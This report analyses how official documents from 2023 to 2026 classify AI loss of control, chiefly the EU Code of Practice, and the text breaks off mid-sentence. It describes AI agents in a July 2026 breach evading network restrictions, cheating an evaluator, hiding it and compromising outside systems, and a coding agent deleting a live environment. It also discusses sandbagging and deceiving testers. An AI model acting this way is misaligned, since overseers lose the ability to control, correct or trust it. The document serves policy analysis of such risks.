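# How Official AI Risk Classifications Place Loss of Human Control, 2023 to 2026

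## What loss of control means and how official documents classify AI risks

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The term covers cases ranging from a software assistant that wrecks a live service while fixing a small bug to a system that nobody can ever switch off. Official definitions differ on how severe and how lasting the loss must be to count. Most official writing on the subject concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and especially the most capable of these, called frontier models.

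Governments and intergovernmental bodies have published many lists of AI risks since 2023, the year the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The lists differ on where loss of control belongs. Some give it its own category, while others file it under malfunction, treat it as a security matter, describe it as a future risk, or leave it out. This report calls that choice "placement". Whether placement is more than a filing decision depends partly on what "loss of control" means in each document.

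### An everyday case and a severe one

In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was given a routine bug to fix. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line.) The agent, which had the access to do so, deleted the production environment, the live system on which the service ran, and rebuilt it. The service was down for 13 hours. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, stresses that the system was working as designed. Nothing in the study's account suggests that the agent resisted anyone or hid anything.

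The July 2026 breach was far more serious. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, according to a page introducing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the agents were in Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July.

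The panel, a UN body of independent experts, treats the breach as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with the intentions of the people responsible for it or the limits they set. That description fits the Amazon outage less well, because the agent there was still pursuing its goal of getting rid of a bug.

Sources disagree about whether either event counts as "loss of control." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience after the breach that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and gave OpenAI's loss of part of its own computing infrastructure as his example. The panel more cautiously calls the breach one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one possible route to losing control. Bollinger and colleagues, writing in June 2026, a few weeks before the breach came to light,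 cite a "Loss of Control Observatory" that has documented hundreds of real-world incidents. Later in the same summary, they state that nobody has confirmed a real-world incident against which to validate their frameworks. Both statements can be true only if "loss of control" means something milder in the observatory's title than in the frameworks.

Other industries' definitions of "loss of control" offer little help with AI, because none of these industries has yet had to account for a machine that is itself in control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked at how safety-critical sectors use the phrase. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flightpath, in motoring that a car is turning away from the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity that somebody has gained unauthorised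 access to personal data.

### Three official definitions

Three definitions carry most of the weight in official writing.

- The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science that governments at the Bletchley summit asked for. Its first edition, of January 2025, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI ends up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".
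- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, of 2025, spells out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It defines the risk as that of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- The UN panel's brief of September 2026 describes a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", in the words of the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

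They sound alike, and they part company on two axes: how bad things must get (severity), and whether people can get control back (reversibility).

The Safety Report's definition of loss of control depends on whether people can regain control, so it excludes a misbehaving AI system that an engineer then shuts down. The second edition, of February 2026, changed the definition slightly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, quotes the new wording, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers a loss that people could reverse at enormous expense, which Stix and colleagues had found unclear in the 2025 edition. The response paper adopts the new wording because it excludes anything short of catastrophe.

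The EU definition has no reversibility condition. Stix and colleagues conclude that it arguably covers things that already happen. Their examples are an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test and a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. In both cases the user could not "reliably direct" the system, and in the database case regaining control was simple.

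That reading overlooks that the Code treats loss of control as a *systemic risk*, a term the AI Act reserves for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition of loss of control sets no minimum severity, but the systemic risk category does, and a wiped database at one company probably falls below it. Quoting the definition alone therefore makes the Code look broader than it is.

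The UN wording resembles the EU's, with small differences. It replaces "modify" with "constrain", which shifts attention from changing the model to holding it within bounds, such as the network restrictions that the OpenAI agents got around. The word "autonomous" excludes systems that only answer questions. The word "or" makes the definition ambiguous. In ordinary English, a person who "cannot read, write or count" can do none of the three. Read that way, the panel's definition requires people to have lost every means of control at once, which excludes the Amazon outage if someone could still have stopped the agent. On a looser reading, any one failure is enough, and the definition includes the outage. The EU wording has the same ambiguity, and Stix and colleagues take the looser reading of it without comment.

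The table applies each definition to the two cases.

| Definition | Severity needed | Reversibility | December 2025 outage | July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 wording | None stated | No clear path back | Outside | Outside, since people halted it |
| Safety Report, 2026 wording | Implied by the cost of recovery | Recovery extremely costly or impossible | Outside | Outside, unless the clean-up counts as extremely costly |
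| EU Code of Practice | None in the definition, some in the category around it | No condition | Inside the wording, probably too small for the category | Inside the wording; the category is arguable |
| UN panel | None stated | No condition | Inside only on the looser reading of "or" | Inside, at least while it lasted |

Most of the cells carry a qualification, which is a fair picture of how much work the definitions leave to whoever applies them.

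### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues responded to this muddle by proposing degrees of loss of control instead of one more definition. They measure severity by how many people an event affects and how badly. Their second measure is persistence, close kin to irreversibility: how hard it is to stop the system from doing further harm, and to interrupt the harm already under way. Apollo's names for the degrees are these:

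- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded* loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict* loss of control: maximally severe and permanent, such as the extinction of humanity.

The boundaries came from a literature review. The team read 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four governance definitions. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the cost of the outcome in dollars, and four of those 12 ended in human extinction. The team based the line between Deviation and Bounded on a threshold from US homeland security planning, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached 1 billion dollars, or about 1.4 billion adjusted for inflation.

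The degrees are useful as vocabulary, but they are weaker as measurements than the paper's graph makes them look. The lowest estimate among the 12 scenarios is about 30 billion dollars, more than twenty times the lower threshold, so the literature supplied no example with a dollar estimate for the Deviation region. Because the scenarios rarely say how long the harm would last, the team used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. Every scenario therefore lands on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show an event that is terrible but quickly reversed, or mild but permanent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut and invite better methods.

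The degrees help show how the official definitions differ. The EU wording by itself starts at Deviation. The Safety Report's 2026 wording starts somewhere in the upper part of Bounded, where recovery is extremely costly, and runs through Strict, where it is impossible. The match with Strict is imperfect because Apollo's example of that degree is extinction, and its review excluded gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that an irreversible loss could instead leave people alive but permanently marginalised in a world run by machines. The Amazon outage is almost certainly a Deviation. The degree of the July breach depends on its total cost.

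### Taking control and handing it over

Loss of control can be active or passive. In *active* loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for a variety of reasons, without the system doing anything hostile. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, trace this distinction to the first edition of the Safety Report. Speed is a separate distinction. Some writers imagine a quick, overt takeover, and others a slow build-up of dependence and weakness until some trigger leads to loss of control. The passive kind is usually slow, and "gradual" is the more common word for it.

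Official documents have described two ways people could lose control of AI from the start. According to Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, the British government's paper for the Bletchley summit included a scenario in which people hand critical roles to misaligned AI systems and find out too late that those systems run the infrastructure. The paper also included a scenario in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

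People can lose control gradually even without an exceptionally capable AI system. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners, found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and unintentionally hand over authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if AI breaks a process they depend on to achieve their goals. The definition also makes control a matter of degree that depends on who holds it and at what level, so a company might lose control of one piece of software and keep control of its business.

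This definition is so wide that it covers nearly everything, and a regulator would struggle to use it. Chin and colleagues acknowledge its breadth when they write that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Still, the gradual route reveals a gap in the narrower official wordings. The EU Code lists possible sources of the risk: misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. These are all traits or actions of the model. The Code does not present the list as complete, but it omits overseers who have stopped paying attention.

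*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control as a malfunction, but it covers the gradual route in its chapter on human autonomy, in another part of the classification, rather than in its loss-of-control chapter. There it mentions the argument that declining decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, though it calls such possibilities highly speculative.

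### What the classifications are for, and who writes them

A risk classification sorts possible harms so that institutions can divide the work of dealing with them. Officials use it to decide which harms to watch for, which model evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) to ask for, and sometimes which legal duty applies. Stix and colleagues describe two problems that a vague entry can cause. Officials may raise the alarm over events far less serious than the risk in question, and come to distrust the whole idea. Or they may miss the early signs of a serious event because they have no agreed picture of what one looks like.

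The documents also differ greatly in legal force. A statute binds the people it names. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. A bill is worded like a statute but binds nobody until it becomes law. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies, but a president can revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI in January 2025.

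A **code of practice** falls between law and advice. The EU's Code came out of long consultation among technical and policy experts and takes its force from the Act. A **standards-body framework** is voluntary guidance from a technical agency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one on generative AI, and China's national cybersecurity standards committee has published an AI Safety Governance Framework. These bodies belong to the state, but their guidance creates few duties. A **risk register** is a government's own list of the threats it plans for, each scored for likelihood and impact. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published a non-binding report on future AI risks.

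A **summit statement** commits its signatories politically but not legally. The Bletchley Declaration names "issues of control" alongside misuse and cybersecurity. Governments issued further statements in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

A **commissioned scientific assessment** is the hardest to read correctly, because governments help produce it but do not write it. Bengio and colleagues worked with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute supplied part of the secretariat, and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. But the advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and according to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments also created the UN panel, through a General Assembly resolution of August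 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding in its first report. The panel presents itself as independent, which has much the same effect as the disclaimer. The findings are those of the panel's members, and no UN member state has endorsed them.

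Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The two bodies have different members, mandates and procedures, so their agreement carries some weight, but they are not fully independent. Their differences are perhaps more informative, because Bengio presided over both definitions, and only one sets a strict condition on recovery while the other has no such condition.

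Expert meetings produce less formal documents. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a May 2026 conference, is a non-binding agenda for researchers.

### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

The last column of the table follows each document's own headings. The placement is "own category" if loss of control, or a plain equivalent such as evading human oversight, has an entry alongside risks like misuse, and "malfunction" if it sits under a heading for failures of AI systems. It is "security" if the document treats loss of control mainly as a threat to national or collective security, "future risk" if the document presents it as a risk that later systems may bring, and "nowhere" if the document does not name it. Where two labels fit, the heading decides, even if the commentary beneath it fits the other label.

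| Date | Document | Body | Force | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Discussion paper for the Bletchley summit | UK government | None | Own category |
| Oct 2023 | Executive order on AI | US President | Bound federal agencies until January 2025 | Security |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the summit | Political | Own category |
| Jul 2024 | Generative AI profile | NIST | Voluntary framework | Nowhere |
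| Sep 2024, revised Sep 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework | China's cybersecurity standards committee | Voluntary framework | Future risk |
| Nov 2024 | Report on future AI risks | OECD | None | Future risk |
| Jan 2025, Feb 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, at governments' request | Scientific assessment | Malfunction |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signatory governments | Political | Nowhere |
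| Jul 2025 | Code of Practice | Independent experts and the European Commission | Code of practice under the AI Act | Own category |
| Sep 2025 | Senate Bill 53 | California legislature | Statute | Own category |
| Sep 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Two US senators | Bill | Own category |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit statement | Signatory governments | Political | Nowhere |
| Jul 2026 | Singapore Consensus | Expert meeting | Research agenda | Own category |
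| Sep 2026 | Brief on AI agents and misalignment | UN scientific panel | Scientific assessment | Security |

The classification of the UN entry is the least certain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its brief about loss of control alone, so the brief has no list of neighbouring risks to show where loss of control belongs. The label is based on the brief's subject, a breach of computer systems, and on the panel's suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel's broader survey, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, has seven domains, none of which is named loss of control.

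The EU AI Act and the Safety Report define "systemic risk" differently, though both concern the same models. In the Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and loss of control is an example. In the Safety Report, "systemic risks" are effects on society at large, and the 2026 edition has two chapters on them, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy. Loss of control is not one of the report's systemic risks.

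## Listed separately in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control separately and sets out the steps a developer must take to address it. The entry is based on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, although the Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention control.

### What the AI Act provides

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard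 changes as the technology does. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate other models.

Control appears in recital 110. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but create no duties. Recital 110 lists risks to which international approaches have drawn attention. The first item pairs intentional misuse with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A later item covers models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, discrimination and disinformation. The recital therefore supports treating control as a systemic risk and ties the problem to misalignment, but it does not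 define control or rank it above the other risks.

Article 55(1) gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing, marketing or using the models. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not list particular risks or specify how much testing is enough.

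The Code fills that gap. Signing it is voluntary, but complying with the Act is not. According to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), however, signatories accept that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a provider that follows every step on loss of control could still, in principle, fall short of the Act.

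### How six risks became four

The AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code and opened each draft to comment. The opening consultation received 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation. Bengio therefore contributed to all three main official definitions.

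The table shows what happened to each risk between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | An example within loss of human oversight | A possible source of loss of control |
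| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation | Listed, if large-scale and harmful | Listed, if it targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Discrimination | Listed | Listed, if large-scale and illegal | Not listed; an example to consider when looking for further risks |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described loss of control only as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The chairs asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk was systemic. The draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable models.

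The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated research into the control entry and renamed the entry "loss of human oversight". It added that systems people could not oversee might threaten public safety or "lead to the realisation of other systemic risks". The second possibility treats loss of oversight partly as a route to another disaster, such as a cyberattack. The draft also added two examples of behaviour, evading human oversight and a tendency to "deceive" (quotation marks in the original).

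By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list and the control entry had its old name back. The final text, in July, defines the risk by whether people can still direct, modify and shut down a model. It drops the phrase "powerful autonomous" and the reference to public safety. These changes made the definition more exact about what control is but less exact about the harm that follows from losing it, which is the source of much of the dispute over its breadth.

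### What a provider must do

Every provider that signs the Code commits to a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes how it will manage systemic risks. The provider must finish the Framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then goes through the following steps for each model.

To identify systemic risks, providers must look for risks of any kind, compile a list of candidates, study their nature and sources, and decide which of them the model really poses. The four "specified" risks, which include loss of control, are exempt from that process. A provider must treat loss of control as an identified risk for every model the chapter covers, however unlikely it believes the risk to be, so it cannot leave loss of control out at this stage because the evidence is weak. This is the most concrete effect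 of listing loss of control separately.

The provider then writes scenarios, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". One might describe a coding agent that switches off the software monitoring it because the software slows its work. To help with this, a long appendix lists sources of risk. The capabilities include operating autonomously, evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement, and detecting when the model is being tested. The propensities, or tendencies, include misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking", collusion with other AI systems, and "harmful resistance to goal modification". The word "harmful", which was absent from the earlier drafts, presumably excludes cases where a model refuses to let a malicious user rewrite its goals.

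The Code treats capabilities and propensities differently. It lists self-replication as a capability, resistance to modification as a propensity, and deception as both. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", so a tester can look for it without deciding whether the model means to mislead anyone. A third group of risk sources covers circumstances, including the "level of human oversight". A provider that reads the appendix carefully could therefore still identify inattentive overseers as a risk, although the entry on loss of control omits them.

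Signatories must gather evidence that does not depend on the particular model, such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews, public surveys and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. The breadth and depth of this evidence should suit the risk, which leaves providers a good deal of discretion. Large loss-of-control incidents are few, so most of the evidence on that risk will be research papers, forecasts and near misses.

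To model each risk, the provider traces the pathways by which each scenario could come true, using methods that are at least "state of the art". It then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can give the probability as a range of percentages and the severity as a range of euros, but the word "moderate" also satisfies the requirement. Samwald and colleagues presumably allowed this because nobody has a good method for quantifying some of these risks. As a result, two providers can satisfy the step with estimates that can't be compared.

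The Code sets a much stricter standard for running evaluations. Model evaluations must be valid within the test setting, valid outside it, and reproducible by others. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most of them. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless the provider searches early and finds none. In that case, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

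A model that can deceive its testers could also make the tests unreliable, a problem that is more acute for loss of control than for the other specified risks. A low score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use techniques that minimise both ordinary underestimation of the model's abilities and this kind of deception, for example by adjusting the model's tools and computing power or by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrow set of examples). The Code sets no numerical limit on how much of either problem may remain.

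A provider can skip the outside evaluators if its new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and it foresees no materially different scenario. Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model may therefore never have been assessed for loss of control. The comparison is especially weak for this risk because benchmarks measure what a model can do much better than what it tends to do.

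Providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance. The tiers must be based on model capabilities and may also include propensities and risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. If tiers do not fit, a provider can use another kind of criterion for most systemic risks, but not for the four specified risks.

A provider therefore has to define a measurable threshold for loss of control by what a model can do, such as copy itself to another server. The advantage is that abilities are easier to test than intentions, and a model that could escape supervision may deserve caution even if it has shown no tendency to do so. The drawback is that a coding agent with modest abilities that often ignores instructions would stay below every capability tier, unless the provider chose to add propensities to the tier definitions.

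The provider also adds a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, evaluations that missed something, and safeguards that fail or that a person or the model itself bypasses. CSET sees the fixed tiers as the critical feature because they prevent companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a launch. That is somewhat too strong, since a provider can revise its Framework, including the tiers, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. These requirements make it harder to change a threshold quietly.

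The provider itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, the provider can go ahead with developing, marketing or using the model. If it is not, the provider must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and start again from the identification step.

The Code's assessment schedule suits misuse better than loss of control. The full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, and again after significant changes. During development, providers only have to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a given amount of training, and these tests do not have to meet the strict standards for evaluations. A would-be bomb-maker needs access to a model, so a check before release comes in time. A misaligned model can do damage while the company is still training it, as happened in the July 2026 breach. The rule on acceptability also applies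 during development, and bad results in the lighter tests can lead to a full assessment, but the Code sets no fixed date for one during development.

The Code's example safeguards include filtering training data that might produce undesirable tendencies, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, releasing it in stages, and defending against its ability to subvert other safeguards. The security commitment goes further towards treating the model as a possible adversary. Its definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by both employees and AI models, and signatories must isolate a model in a sandbox to reduce the risk that it copies out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A provider that publishes a model's weights no longer has to secure them. This is sensible as a rule about theft but awkward for loss of control, because the provider cannot recall or shut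 down copies that strangers hold.

**Reporting to the AI Office.** The provider writes a Model Report for each model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim version. The provider must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. Providers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit for cutting off outside scrutiny.

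The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days from learning of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The five-day deadline applies if a model copies out its own weights. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

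Loss of control has no deadline of its own. A model that ignored its operators for a week and harmed nobody would trigger none of the four deadlines. It would probably count as a "near miss", which the provider should record and may have to reflect in its Model Report. The separate entry therefore governs what providers look for in advance, but a deadline applies only when some other kind of harm occurs.

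### The case for a separate entry

The second draft of the Code sets out its criteria. Some come directly from the Act. Others concern whether the harm arrives quickly, sets off further harm, is hard or impossible to reverse, or comes from a small number of actors or events. The practical criteria are whether major international documents already recognise the risk, whether a provider can meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone has shown that such assessment works.

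Loss of control fits the second group of characteristics well. A system that resists shutdown could outpace the people responding to it, and the worst scenarios are irreversible by definition. The final text keeps these qualities as "contributing characteristics", which support classifying a risk as systemic but are not required. Irreversibility is therefore one of several reasons for listing loss of control, even though the Code leaves it out of its definition of the risk.

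The test of international recognition is less independent than it looks. The European Commission's second draft cites, among other documents, the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, and the OECD's report on future AI risks. The interim report places loss of control under malfunction, and the OECD report places it under future risk. Both support the claim that the risk deserves attention, but neither supports giving it a separate heading.

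A better argument for listing loss of control separately appears in the drafting principles of the first three drafts. The chairs wrote that measures might need to differ between intentional and unintentional risks, and gave misalignment as their example of an unintentional risk. The entries for CBRN and cyber offence mostly concern what a model enables people to do, and a company can reduce those risks by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Teaching refusal does little to prevent harmful behaviour that nobody requested. A provider that assessed loss of control only as a branch of cyber offence might test whether the model helps hackers and never test how it behaves when an operator tries to stop it. The separation is clearer for assessment than for safeguards, though, because some of the remedies come from ordinary computer security, as the section on insider threats shows.

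The remaining argument is precaution. Signatories recognise the precautionary principle as particularly relevant where missing or poor data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", and accept that they should extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. This approach responds to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The Code commits signatories to looking for risks early but leaves them to judge what they find.

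### Objections and replies

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, had been among the sharpest critics of the entry. In its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), it called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". Its larger complaint was that the drafters had nearly missed what it considered the main danger, unintentional harm from companies putting immature AI into widespread commercial use. Its example was faults in AI-written code causing a global outage like the one that followed the CrowdStrike software failure.

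Hugging Face's complaint about the definition was fair when it was made, and the final wording largely addresses it. The Code leaves the missing threat model to each provider, which must write one in the form of scenarios and pathways. The word "speculative" is also harder to defend since the breach, although one incident does not make the irreversible scenarios likely. The two positions are closer than they first seem, because a coding agent that takes down a live service, as Amazon's did in December 2025, fits both the kind of accident Hugging Face wanted the drafters to consider and the wording of the loss-of-control entry.

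Another of Hugging Face's criticisms still holds. It noted that several large developers already organised their safety policies around the risks on the draft list, and suspected that the drafters had chosen those risks because big companies would agree to them. Smaller developers, who depend on shared research, would find it harder to comply where the science was unsettled. The second draft, published a week later, explicitly counted "established practice", including work by model providers, as a reason to list a risk. This is defensible, since a duty that nobody knows how to perform would be meaningless, but it means that companies helped shape the list through what they had already chosen to study. Smaller firms could write less detailed reports and possibly get help from the AI Office.

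The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, objected that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current, documented risks to fundamental rights. It accepted that the drafters should weigh likelihood together with severity, as the Act's definition of risk requires. Loss of control is clearly severe enough to be listed, but the Code does not establish how likely it is. The drafters listed the risk before anyone had to estimate its probability, and then allowed that estimate to be a single word.

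The most authoritative version of the rights objection came from politicians who had negotiated the AI Act. In March 2025, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". They called this dangerous and undemocratic, and argued that a code of practice could not narrow a law that Parliament and Council had agreed. They did not ask the drafters to remove loss of control. Their case rests on the Act's definition, which names fundamental rights, and on recital 110. The recital also covers control, in a part they do not quote, so it supports listing loss of control as well as the rights risks.

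The final text partly answers them. Signatories must again consider discrimination, because fundamental rights became one of five types of risk that they all must consider, with non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes among the examples. But a provider can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, whereas it can never rule out loss of control at the identification stage. The drafters could argue that discrimination also occurs with much simpler models, so it is less "specific to high-impact capabilities". But that argument was equally available in December 2024, when they applied the same statutory test and kept discrimination on the list, and their published criteria do not explain why they later removed it.

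The opposite worry is that the control entry covers too much, since Stix and colleagues read it as including small failures. The identification step does not filter these out. The filter is an interpretive clause that requires signatories, in cases of doubt, to read the list in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Each provider must still decide where small failures of control end and systemic risk begins, and providers may draw that line in quite different places.

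The AI Office raised a further objection in a note in the second draft. It pointed out that "systemic risk" is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. Some of the drafters' criteria and the list of risks might therefore belong in official guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so loss of control is a compulsory category only for providers that sign.

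### Signatories and enforcement

CSET reported that when the Code came out in July 2025, Meta had already announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. Those four, along with Amazon and Microsoft, had signed by 2 August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes loss of control.

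Meta still has to comply with Article 55 and must show by other means that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks. Signatories have agreed that loss of control is a systemic risk, but Meta has more room to dispute this. To hold Meta to the same view, the Commission would have to rely on the Act's general definition and on a recital that creates no duties, perhaps using the Code as evidence of what careful companies do.

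The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. It can now demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The July breach happened about three weeks before these powers began. If the five-day rule applied to it, OpenAI's first report was due before the Commission could fine anyone for missing the deadline.

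For signatories, enforcement on loss of control will depend largely on documents the companies write themselves. The AI Office can use the samples and test results in the Model Report to check whether a provider stayed within its own tiers. Enforcement would be harder if a provider stayed within tiers it had set too high. The Commission would then have to argue that the provider's justification was inadequate, even though no agreed threshold exists for this risk.

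## Listed separately in US state law and federal bills

The EU's Code requires providers to treat loss of control as a risk of every model they assess. US state laws and federal bills also list it separately, but the state laws cover it only when the possible harm is very large. California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly identical clauses. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a definition with no general harm threshold.

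### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

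The law turns on the term "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

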